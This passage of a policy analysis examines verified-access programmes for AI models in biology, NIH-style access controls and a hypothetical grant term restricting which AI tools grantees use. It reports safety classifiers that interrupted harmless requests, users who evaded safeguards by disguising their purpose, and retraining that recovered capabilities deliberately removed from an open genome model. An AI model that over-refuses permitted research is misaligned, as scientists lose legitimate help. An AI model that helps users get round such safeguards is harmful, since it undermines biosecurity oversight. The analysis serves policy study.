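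NIH's logs have a similar limit. The repositories must record logins, requests and downloads, but these records do not show what a researcher does with a file afterwards. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has called for NIH to monitor users proactively. NIH (2025) cited that call in December, when it proposed a single policy for protecting participants' data. Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH published its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) in April. No final policy seems to have appeared since.

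### The power of a funder and the power of a holder

NIH's authority over the people who supply genomic data comes from its grants. Under its policy, NIH (2014) expects scientists who use its money to produce large-scale human genomic data to deposit the data in an approved repository. A company that sequences its patients at its own expense has no such duty.

NIH has authority over the people who use the data because it holds the data. A drug company with no federal grant still needs a signing official, an approved project and a signed agreement before NIH will give it the data. The University of Michigan's *NIH Issues Update on Genomic Data Sharing* tells researchers that the security standard applies whether or not NIH funds their project.

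The holder of a resource can also withdraw access to it, which is a more practical penalty. NIH can immediately cut off a researcher or a whole institution from all its controlled data, and it can ask a court to prohibit further misuse. Withdrawing data from someone who misused them is easier to defend than ending a large grant over a small purchase. It is also much faster than a fraud case, and it works against people who receive no federal money, whom the False Claims Act would probably not cover because they have made no claim for payment.

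A funder that does not run an AI tool can act only through its grants. It can tell grantees which tools to use and penalise those who don't comply, but it cannot close a scientist's account with a private developer, and it has no power over biologists funded by others. The developer can refuse or remove any user, whoever funds them, much as NIH can deny or revoke access to its data.

There is a partial exception if the funder pays for the tool. NIH writes access terms into its awards to developers who build or maintain its repositories, and it revised those terms in *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026). A funder could likewise set access rules for an AI model whose development it supports. This would mainly help with specialised academic tools, because most of the leading general-purpose models come from companies that do not depend on research grants.

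### What AI access could borrow

The identity login would be the easiest part to reuse. It already passes each researcher's access permissions to repositories in a standard format, so an AI developer could in principle accept the same login instead of checking every biologist's documents itself. NIH would have to let private companies connect, and the login would prove only a researcher's identity.

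Signing officials could confirm whether the applicant works at the institution and in what role, which a university is better placed to know than a developer in another state. But these officials are administrators, and reviewing a form for half an hour would not equip them to judge whether a virology experiment is safe.

Project-level approval would suit a small number of risky uses. A developer could compare the approved description with what the scientist asks the model, which NIH cannot do once someone has downloaded a file. Project-level approval would work poorly for ordinary use, because biologists ask an AI tool many small questions they did not plan in advance. NIH's rule on who may apply would also need changing or careful supervision, since graduate students and postdocs do much of the daily laboratory work.

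The review committees would be much harder to reuse for AI access. Their members check whether a proposed use respects the limits on the data, but a committee on AI access would need people who understand how pathogens become more dangerous. It might also face far more applicants than the 1,123 investigators who use dbGaP in a year.

The security standard is the most expensive part of NIH's system, but a hosted AI tool could operate mostly without it, because only the model's answers would reach the university's computers and most of those would be harmless.

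## Verified-access programmes for AI in biology

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, both let biologists apply for more help than their public models give. A funder that wanted its grantees to use verified-access AI tools would have to start from programmes like these, which are new and still changing.

### Why the public models hold back

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Fable for anyone and Mythos only for customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for version 5.1 of both, says that Fable has extra safeguards against certain tasks in "dual-use" fields such as biology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Version 5.2, current in late November 2026, has the same arrangement.

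The safeguards depend on classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky requests. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes how Anthropic trains them on written rules that separate permitted from restricted content. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable, a model from Anthropic's generally weaker Opus line answers instead. A student who asks how vaccines work should get an answer from Fable, while a virologist who asks how to alter a viral protein will probably get one from Opus.

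Anthropic decides how strict a model's biology restrictions should be by testing how much the model could help someone make a weapon. For Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and the company ran automated tests and held a tabletop exercise with PhD-level biologists and AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor but fell short of the next risk tier in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to danger. Anthropic therefore kept the existing biology restrictions without adding stronger ones.

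The restricted abilities are also useful. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, which is often the first step towards a drug, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. One target was a protein from the deadly Nipah virus, so this kind of work could lead to a treatment. But a model that is good at designing helpful molecules may also be good at designing harmful ones.

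A design on a computer may be a long way from a weapon. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that only a few AI-designed drugs have reached clinical trials and that none has passed the final phase. The comparison is imperfect, because trials take years to establish that a drug is safe and effective, and an attacker could skip them. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill as well as advice, so DNA screening remains useful even if an AI safeguard fails.

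### What the restrictions cost researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the subjects on which Fable still passed requests to Opus 5. Fable's classifiers had also been interrupting people who asked ordinary medical questions. After Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifiers, they interrupted 85 per cent fewer harmless requests about medicine and elementary biology.

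That improvement did little for the virologist, whose questions the company still redirected. OpenAI has a similar problem, and acknowledges in *Life science research special access program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. There seems to be no published estimate of how much time or how many projects biologists have lost as a result.

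Benchmark scores give a rough idea of what a researcher loses when a weaker model takes over. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent in Anthropic's tests and Opus 5 scored 29.0. A biologist whom the classifiers sent to Opus 5 was using a model that completed little more than half as many tasks. The gap later narrowed, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 58.7 for Opus 5.5.

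Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent on the same tasks, less than one point above Fable 5.2. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore had little effect on the average across many kinds of science, though a toxicologist could run into them every day while a physicist may never notice them.

### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

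Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) with the US government. Participants can use Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research and development, while its other safeguards remain in place. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company had enrolled its first participants by August. In September it limited Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations and said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. By late November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

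In its launch announcements, Anthropic describes the participants only as vetted individuals and organisations. A university cannot tell from this description how the company would judge a particular virology project, and a funder would want to know that before sending grantees to Anthropic.

Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Some laboratories will dislike this, especially those with unpublished drug designs. The company is introducing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps prompts and responses on cloud systems the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. By default, the customer also does any human review. This protects confidential work, but the first person to read a suspicious exchange may be a colleague of the scientist who wrote it.

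Through a separate programme, AI for Science, Anthropic gives scientists up to $50,000 per project in free credits for its models, and puts applications through a biosecurity assessment. But in August the company still limited biologists and chemists to Opus models, so the credits did not give them access to the restricted abilities. Under Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, however, projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers could be eligible for exemptions.

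Research funders are already helping scientists get AI tools. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced 20 partners in October, including scientific foundations and research institutions. These partnerships do not require anyone to use the tools.

### What OpenAI asks of an institution

OpenAI publishes its contract terms for biologists and, in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, invites organisations to apply to use its mainline models for legitimate life-science work. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and describe a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before it approves the application and at any time afterwards.

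Approved uses can include vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching, but an institution may pursue only those described in its application. OpenAI therefore checks the person, the institution and the general purpose, but does not require scientists to get each experiment approved.

The institution must also have channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insiders who might abuse their access, such as periodic reviews of who has an account. It must name someone to oversee access, and it must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline NIH sets for reporting a data breach.

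Much of this depends on applicants ticking boxes to confirm that they have the controls. DNA suppliers similarly attested to their own screening under the 2024 framework. But OpenAI is better placed than a laboratory that relied on a supplier's attestation, because it can demand evidence and treat a false answer as a serious breach of contract.

University lawyers may worry more about the clause in which the institution agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally make such promises. The exemption might cover some public universities, but it would not cover a small private institute.

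OpenAI reserves its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for a separate programme. It launched the model in April 2026 for selected business customers. According to Axios, they had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security and governance. The preview was for qualified customers in the United States, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026). OpenAI has since expanded access for eligible organisations, according to its page *Rosalind*.

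OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers some public-health teams free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work such as modelling epidemics, watching for outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures. OpenAI also describes a special access programme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. Those institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. They request an application through their OpenAI account representative, which excludes laboratories without one.

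| | Anthropic's LSVP | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Life-science researchers | Organisations, through an authorised person | Organisations doing specialised life-science research |
| What the developer checks | Anthropic vets individuals and organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and research purpose | Research purpose, security and governance |
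| What approval unlocks | Mythos, with safeguards for professional biology | Mainline models for approved biology uses | OpenAI's most capable biology model |
| Records and oversight | 30-day data retention by default | Institution oversees access and reports suspected misuse within 24 hours | Institution must maintain security and governance controls |
| How access ends | Anthropic can block the user | OpenAI can suspend or terminate access without a refund | OpenAI can withdraw access to the hosted model |
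| Who is left out | Organisations outside the US in September 2026, with wider access planned | Individuals without an organisation; small groups that lack the required controls | Customers outside the US at the April 2026 launch |

A three-person start-up would find OpenAI's terms hard to meet. For instance, they require separating duties so that no one person controls every step, which is difficult when three people share all the work. A large university already has a compliance office and a legal department, so it has more people to fill in the forms and monitor the accounts, but this does not show that its scientists are more trustworthy.

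### Losing access

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* retells a New York Times report about users whom Anthropic cut off in 2026. They had reportedly evaded its geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked them without knowing whether they were trying to make a dangerous pathogen. A developer can therefore act on weaker evidence than a funder would usually need to end a grant.

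The same freedom is a problem for honest scientists who look suspicious. OpenAI's contract lets it suspend an institution "in its sole discretion", so a laboratory suspended by mistake would depend on the company to reconsider.

Governments can also interrupt access. In 2026, Anthropic made an earlier model, Mythos 5, temporarily unavailable, then restored access for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls on the model and gave its approval. A laboratory that plans a three-year project around one restricted model takes a considerable risk and should keep a second way of doing the work.

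### Biological design tools that anyone can download

Many biological design tools are open-weight, and scientists run them on their own computers. For its protein-binding test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, open-source protein design and folding software that anybody can download.

Anthropic also used Mythos 5.1 to speed up seven open-source biology models by up to 2.5 times. It estimated that the changes would cut computing costs by 30 to 60 per cent on some large analyses, and it plans to publish them. Academic laboratories will benefit, but so will anyone else who downloads the improved software, because the access controls on Mythos 5.1 do not cover software that Anthropic releases.

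Few biological AI tools have built-in safeguards. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 per cent, or about 11, had any. Many of the others do harmless things and need no safeguard, so this figure is less worrying than it sounds. The review's figures on the highest-performing tools are more worrying, as 23 per cent had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source.

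Some developers try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether further training could undo this exclusion. Training Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans made it better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen.

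The retrained model could also identify some mutations that help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape immunity, although the additional training had not included that virus. It did so poorly, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment showed that a user with the model's parameters and the missing data can recover some of what the developers tried to remove. It did not show that Evo 2 could design a working human virus.

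Google DeepMind partly restricted access to AlphaFold 3, an AI model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In November 2024 it published the code but required academics to request the parameters, which they could use only for non-commercial work. This let the company decide who received the parameters, but it cannot see how recipients use them. The arrangement also distinguishes academic users from commercial ones, which does not indicate who might be dangerous.

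### Proposals for managed access

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) discusses both safeguards built into a tool and managed access, in which the developer controls who can use it. Managed access can vary by tool. For example, a developer could let anyone use a program that predicts the shape of ordinary enzymes, but require proof of identity and purpose to use one that designs viral proteins.

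The main objection to verified access is that it fits poorly with how academic biologists work. They download tools to examine them, adapt them and combine them with others, and a hosted version allows much less of this. Hosting also costs money for as long as people use the tool, and a university team whose grant has ended may have nobody to run the servers or check applicants. Publishing the parameters is cheap and keeps the tool available after the project ends.

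Managed access also comes too late for tools that are already public, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. It could still matter for the next generation of tools if they are much more capable. A developer would have to decide whether to restrict access before release, when it knows least about what users will do with the tool.

Another proposal, Axios reports, comes from an international group of more than 100 scientists, who have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI. Controlling data has an advantage over restricting finished models, because it prevents teams without access to dangerous data from training open models on it. It would also hinder the kind of retraining that Black and colleagues carried out. But much viral sequence data is already public, so controls would work best for new experimental results, such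 as measurements of which mutations make a virus spread more easily.

To protect privacy, NIH already restricts who may have models trained on controlled human genomes. A similar rule could cover models trained on pathogen data, though someone would first have to decide which data are dangerous enough to warrant it.

### Why a biologist might enrol without being told to

A laboratory gets no direct benefit from using a DNA supplier that screens orders. It receives the same gene either way, and screening may delay the order. Funders have therefore had to make using such suppliers a condition of their grants. Biologists, however, have a reason to apply for verified access to AI even if no funder requires it, because those who pass the check get more from the model than the public does.

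AI developers can also have a stronger commercial reason than DNA companies to verify their customers. A DNA company that questions its customers may lose some of them to a competitor that doesn't. If an AI company already blocks advanced biology for the public, verification lets it serve customers it would otherwise turn away.

The appeal of verified access depends on the researcher's work. A yeast geneticist who mainly wants help with statistics can use a public model, so has little reason to apply. A team that designs proteins has more to gain, but the advantage may be small. On a test of protein-binder design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent. Anthropic ran Opus without its safeguards for that comparison, so ordinary customers may get worse results from Opus.

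The team has to weigh those gains against the application, the data retention and any legal risk its university must accept. The model's price may be a smaller concern. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Its prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. At those rates, a laboratory would pay $1,200 if the model read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million.

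The incentive to enrol is also weakest for the people the checks are meant to stop. Someone with a dangerous project has good reason to avoid an identity check and use open-weight tools instead, even if they are harder to operate. Verified access can deny that person the best hosted tools, but high enrolment among legitimate biologists would not show that it had done so.

Developers could also remove the incentive to enrol. Enrolment is attractive only while companies limit the biology help their public models give, and each company decides how much to limit it. If a competitor offered equally good help to any paying customer, many scientists would use that instead of applying for verified access.

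## A grant condition on AI use, worked through

Some biologists gain too little from verified access to apply for it on their own. A funder could require them to have it, much as the White House now requires grantees to buy DNA from Adherent Suppliers. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for such a condition, although several organisations have made similar proposals.

### The nearest proposals

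In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) recommend that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, and pay for new hosting platforms. NTI's slide deck *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* names NIH and the National Science Foundation as agencies that should support such platforms. These proposals would fund access checks but would not restrict which tools biologists use.

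*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology requests AI models refuse, recommends opening some restricted content to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes requiring grant applicants to disclose how they plan to use AI, with more detail for risky uses. Neither proposal sets rules on which AI tools a grantee may use. In September 2026, two House science chairmen asked the Energy Department, NIH and the National Science Foundation what further authority they needed to protect biotechnology research. Mondaq's summary of the letters mentions AI as a source of new risks but doesn't mention any condition on its use.

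Federal agencies have seldom set conditions on how grantees use AI. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, searched 40,514 funding notices that non-defence agencies published between 2009 and 2024. They found 407 that funded or encouraged AI, and only nine grant programmes with criteria or conditions specific to it. The White House budget office exempted grants from its 2024 rules on AI risk, even though the executive order that led to those rules also led to the DNA synthesis screening framework.

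One of their examples shows what can go wrong when a grant has no condition on AI use. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid for security cameras in public housing, and some local officials used them with facial recognition to watch tenants and gather evidence for evictions. HUD told members of Congress that the officials had broken no rule, because the grant terms did not mention AI. HUD then banned automated surveillance in future grants.

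The two biosecurity policies of 2026 also do not restrict which AI tools biologists use. NSTM-6 places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies when a scientist plans to make or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer. It prohibits the computer work itself only when a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. It also directs OSTP to set up a group to monitor AI in biology.

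### A model award term

The following term is therefore modeled on the synthesis policy, and its list of tasks comes from the July policy. No agency has adopted or proposed it.

1. **Research.** This term covers life-science research that this award funds, wholly or partly.
2. **Tasks.** A "listed task" means designing a change to a biological agent, or predicting the effects of one, if the change could produce an outcome named in the July 2026 policy.
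3. **Tools.** A "verified tool" is an AI model whose developer checks each user's identity, affiliation and purpose, and which is on the certifier's public list on the day of use.
4. **Duty.** The recipient must follow version A, B or C, as the award specifies.
5. **Certification.** Each year an authorised official certifies that the recipient has trained covered staff, kept the records below and reported every breach it knows of.
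6. **Records.** For each listed task done with AI, the recipient records the user, date, project, tool and purpose, and keeps the record for eight years. It need not keep prompts or answers.
7. **Subawards.** The recipient includes this term in any subaward for covered research.

The first clause is deliberately narrow. A laboratory could avoid it by moving a project to private funding, which is why ARI wants the DNA condition to hold entire institutions responsible. But a university can send all its DNA orders through one purchasing system, and it has no equivalent system for AI use. An institution-wide AI condition would apply to every undergraduate who asks a chatbot about influenza. It would also be harder to defend in court.

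Clause 2 borrows seven outcomes, including widening the range of hosts an agent can infect and recreating an eradicated agent. Universities already compare whole projects with this list, but a student would have to apply it to each question. The clause omits the July policy's test of serious harm to society, which gives the student one less thing to judge but also means the clause covers some harmless work. Carter and Butchello describe a model that designs gene-therapy viruses able to evade a patient's immunity. They rate it as only a medium risk because it is unlikely to work for other viruses. Agencies would have to publish worked examples to show whether the clause covers such a design.

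The definition of a verified tool allows both downloaded and hosted models. Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels and recommend stricter checks at each higher level. At the second level, a developer might confirm an institutional email address. At the third, it could also look at identity documents and publications, and at the fourth, it would check plans for a specific project. A user who reaches the tool only through the developer's servers would face the checks for the level below, since the developer can still monitor the work. An openly released model could not qualify, because nobody checks who downloads it.

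Sometimes no verified tool will support the research. *BioTIER* recommends that developers refuse one class of dangerous content to everyone except people testing the safeguards. It would also allow restrictions on the most dangerous listed pathogens to apply even to verified scientists. Without a waiver from the grant condition, a laboratory that studies one of those pathogens might be unable to use AI for its main work.

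Under Clause 5, the official certifies only what the university itself did, because no administrator can truthfully certify that nobody in a laboratory used a chatbot the condition doesn't allow. A false certification might expose the university to liability under the False Claims Act. The July policy goes further by requiring each lead scientist to state in writing whether a proposal could involve dangerous research. An independent review body may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and a funder could audit AI records in the same way.

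The records clause resembles a proposal in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), whose controls for one tier of pathogen data include audit logs and "intent logging", a record of why someone wants to use the data. Keeping prompts as well would give an investigator much more information, but the university would then hold eight years of unpublished ideas that a rival or a hacker might want.

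### Three versions of the duty

Version A reads, "Use a verified tool for every listed task." This would require biologists to use AI even for work they could do well with published papers and hand calculations. It also wouldn't prevent a scientist from asking an unverified model first and then repeating the question on a verified one.

Version B reads, "Use no unverified AI tool for a listed task." It matches the DNA rule most closely because it restricts the choice of supplier without requiring anyone to buy. But the analogy fails for a model that runs inside the laboratory. An outside company screens a DNA order and can refuse to send the material, whereas forbidding a vaccine researcher to run an open-weight model doesn't stop anyone else who has downloaded it from using it.

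Version C requires everyone who works on a covered project to be enrolled with at least one verified tool. It restricts scientists the least, because they can still use other tools. It is also the only version for which a funder could check compliance from a list of names.

### A twelve-person virology laboratory

This example uses a hypothetical university laboratory that studies how a respiratory virus escapes antibodies, so that it can design better vaccines. The laboratory has a lead scientist, a manager, two technicians, four postdocs and four students. A federal grant pays for work by eight of these people, and a foundation pays for a separate project by the other four. The university has an institutional account with a verified-access programme. One student on the federal project also pays for a personal AI account, and the laboratory keeps an open-weight protein model on its own server.

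Predicting which mutations help the virus escape immunity is a listed task, so the term applies to the laboratory's everyday work on the federal project. The table assumes that all eight people on that project have enrolled.

| What happens | A: use verified tools | B: use no unverified tool | C: enrol all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federally funded postdoc predicts mutations with the institutional account | Complies | Complies | Complies |
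| She works out the mutations from published papers, without AI | Breach | Complies | Complies |
| The student asks the same question from his personal account | Breach, unless he also uses a verified tool | Breach | Complies |
| A technician on the federal project runs the open-weight model | Breach, unless she also uses a verified tool | Breach | Complies |
| A postdoc on the foundation's project uses the open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

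The case in the last row is the hardest to police because the two projects study the same virus, and people in a laboratory of twelve will help each other. If the foundation's postdoc runs a prediction and shares the result at a group meeting, the federal project benefits from a task that the term did not cover. The foundation could close this gap by adding the same term to its own grant. Some private funders already cooperate on biosecurity through the Bio Funders Compact, which began in June 2024 with three signatories, according to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*.

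### What the funder could see

When the laboratory orders a gene, the university gets an invoice, the supplier keeps a record and a parcel arrives. An AI query may leave no comparable trace. The institutional AI account produces a list of users and perhaps a bill, but some research accounts are free. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) notes that Anthropic alone has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific groups.

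The funder could ask for the list of enrolled staff and the annual certification. It could also inspect the laboratory's log, though the log would contain only the tasks that scientists chose to record. The AI developer has better evidence because it can see the questions scientists ask. But Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for only 30 days by default, so most of that evidence may have been deleted by the time the university signs its annual certification.

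The student's personal account is harder still to check. His bank statement shows the subscription but not what he asked. The university's network might record that his laptop connected to an AI company, but not his question, and it would record nothing if he worked from home. Once the model on the local server has been downloaded, there may be no record of its use unless the laboratory sets one up.

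An auditor could partly check the log against the laboratory's DNA orders. If the laboratory bought forty variants of a viral protein in March and its log contains no AI work that month, the auditor could ask how the team chose them. The team might say that a postdoc chose them by hand, and the auditor might be unable to disprove it. Still, a design has to become physical DNA before anyone can test it, and NSTM-6 will generate an eight-year record at that point. The AI term would mainly add an explanation of where the sequences came from.

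Version B would therefore burden honest laboratories, while dishonest ones could ignore it with little risk. A whistleblower might report a violation, but a personal chat is easier to hide than the missing security controls in the defence cases. FAS also notes that agencies recover money over procedural faults but almost never withhold it when grantees break substantive grant requirements, so an agency would probably act on a missing certificate but ignore a questionable query.

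### Would wider enrolment make the public safer?

The condition would not stop a malicious outsider, who has no grant to lose, so any benefit would have to be indirect. Developers limit how much their public models help with biology, but every limit also blocks some legitimate scientists. If most of those scientists had verified access, a developer could restrict the public model further with less harm to research.

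Imagine that 1,000 virologists regularly run into a public model's restrictions. Tightening those restrictions will hinder 700 of them if 300 have verified access, but only 100 if 900 do. Wider enrolment could also make suspicious use easier to spot. When nearly every working virologist has a verified account, an unverified user who asks a detailed question about viral escape is less likely to be one of them and deserves a closer look.

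This argument holds only if tighter limits would prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites controlled studies and new benchmarks suggesting that AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but says larger studies are needed to confirm this. The benefit would also depend on the most capable tools staying behind access controls.

The bigger weakness is that a mandate might mainly add people who don't need verified access. Virologists who keep hitting the restrictions already have a reason to apply, and enrolling a technician who uses AI to tidy spreadsheets would not reduce the amount of legitimate research blocked by tighter restrictions on the public model. A funder could therefore report a large rise in enrolment that made almost no difference.

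A mandate would help more where a scientist wants access but the university has not arranged it. Lavinda examined ten academic programmes that offer AI models or computing, including Anthropic's programme for life scientists. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access lasted. For eight or nine programmes, depending on which AI model coded the terms, the public terms did not make clear that a scientist who won an award could use it without further action by the institution. The models' answers to this last question often differed, so the figure is only a rough guide.

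Lavinda also describes her attempt to use a 25-seat workspace she had been awarded. Her university required a review even for free AI tools. She submitted a request limited to public or unrestricted research information and received an automated ticket, but after 18 days she had no substantive reply. One researcher's experience cannot show how common such delays are, but the model term could usefully require the recipient to decide within 30 days whether a covered scientist may use a verified tool. This would put the duty on the institution, which is causing the delay, and would help the scientists whose enrolment matters most.

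Verified scientists can also misuse their access. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described the people it caught bypassing its biosecurity safeguards as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. Some of them might have enrolled if they had been eligible, which supports the case for a legitimate route to access. But the incident also shows that working scientists sometimes break the rules, and a larger programme would have more accounts for someone to abuse or steal.

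Finally, a developer could verify the new customers' identities but leave its public model unchanged, so that anyone could still get answers to the same questions. The certifier could prevent this by listing a tool only if its developer also restricts listed tasks for the public. With that requirement, the enrolment argument is plausible, though it is stronger for a rule covering only scientists who do listed tasks than for one covering all staff.

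### Who would certify the tools

NIST will verify DNA screeners, so its AI centre is the obvious candidate to verify AI tools. The centre was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says it will help industry to develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks, including biosecurity. The centre works on the right subject, but its stated duties do not include certifying products for a compulsory list.

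CAISI also has very little money. Its 2026 budget is $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it could use more resources and said the government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more in industry.

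Its independence is in doubt too. ABC News (2026) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the centre had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A published list of approved tools would be worth a lot of money to the companies on it, so scientists would want to know that nobody had added or removed a name as a political favour. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that establishing the centre in law would at least help to insulate it.

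Other parts of the government might do some of the work. A June 2026 executive order on AI directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to act, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). But these agencies know more about finance and computer security than about virology. NIH knows more biology and already runs a login that checks researchers' identities, though it would be funding the scientists whose tools it approved.

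Whoever does it should certify the developer's access programme, not each model, because programmes change more slowly. Anthropic moved from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 in under three months, so an approval that took three months could be out of date by the time it was granted. A tester could apply with a false affiliation or a weak project description to see whether the developer notices, then check whether the public model refuses listed tasks. This resembles the red-teaming that NIST is to do for DNA suppliers. CAISSI could probably test a handful of large developers on its present budget, but it could not examine the hundreds of specialised biological tools that university groups have released.

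Funders could also make verification easier without imposing a condition. Carter and Butchello include grant documents in the evidence developers might check before giving access to the riskiest tools. NIH could confirm electronically that a scientist applying for access works on a funded project, which would spare both the scientist and the developer some paperwork.

### Legal limits

Courts let the government attach conditions to its money, within limits. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court compared federal grants to contracts and held that Congress must state its conditions clearly, so that states know what they are accepting. The Court has since applied similar reasoning to private recipients. Clause 2 is the weakest part of the model term under this test, because a scientist may not know whether a change "could produce" a listed outcome. The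 changing list of tools is less of a problem if grantees can easily look it up and have time to switch when a tool is removed.

Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. The Court let Congress withhold some highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, because young drivers' drinking affected road safety. A rule about designing viruses clearly relates to a virology grant, but it would be much harder to justify as a condition on a university's grant for studying medieval history.

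An agency also needs authority from Congress for the conditions it writes. President Trump's May 2025 order covers DNA screening and dangerous experiments but does not tell agencies to restrict grantees' AI tools, and an executive order cannot create a power that Congress has withheld. Judges may read such limits strictly. In January 2026 the First Circuit upheld a ruling against NIH's 15 per cent cap on indirect costs, the overheads that universities charge to grants, because Congress had used spending laws to stop the agency from changing the existing system.

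Bateyko and Levy observe that agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun. A funder would do better to put the term into new awards and renewals, though a five-year grant signed a week before the term took effect might not be covered for years. The rules governing federal grants may also change. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a blog post, describes a White House proposal to rewrite the common rulebook for these grants, and cites a *Science* editorial warning that agencies could then end multiyear awards without due process.

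A grant condition on AI use raises a free speech question. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal HIV/AIDS money adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that the government may decide what its own programme pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. Under that reasoning, the government can probably restrict which AI tools a scientist uses for federally funded work. A rule that also banned the student from asking his personal chatbot about viruses for a project the government did not fund would be much more vulnerable to challenge. In September 2025, a federal judge relied partly on the First Amendment when she ruled against the government's cuts to Harvard's research funding. The government appealed, but the ruling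 suggests that conditions affecting a university's wider intellectual life are legally risky.

A university that lost a grant under the term might have to challenge the term in one court and seek the money in another, while its laboratory went without funding. In *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, decided in August 2025, a divided Supreme Court let a large group of grant terminations go ahead because claims about them probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. But the Court left in place the lower court's decision against the NIH guidance behind the terminations.

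### Objections from laboratories and universities

Scientists may fear becoming dependent on one company. If only one developer meets the standard, the condition gives it a captive market, and the company could raise its prices or suspend a laboratory by mistake. A funder can reduce this risk by naming a standard instead of a product and by pausing the requirement whenever fewer than two suitable tools are listed. The funder should also let laboratories finish a project with the tool they started on.

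Confidentiality worries are also reasonable, because a prompt may contain an unpublished vaccine design. The model term keeps prompts out of the university's records but can't stop the developer from storing them. Requiring certified developers to offer customer-controlled storage, as Anthropic is beginning to do, would address much of this concern but weaken monitoring.

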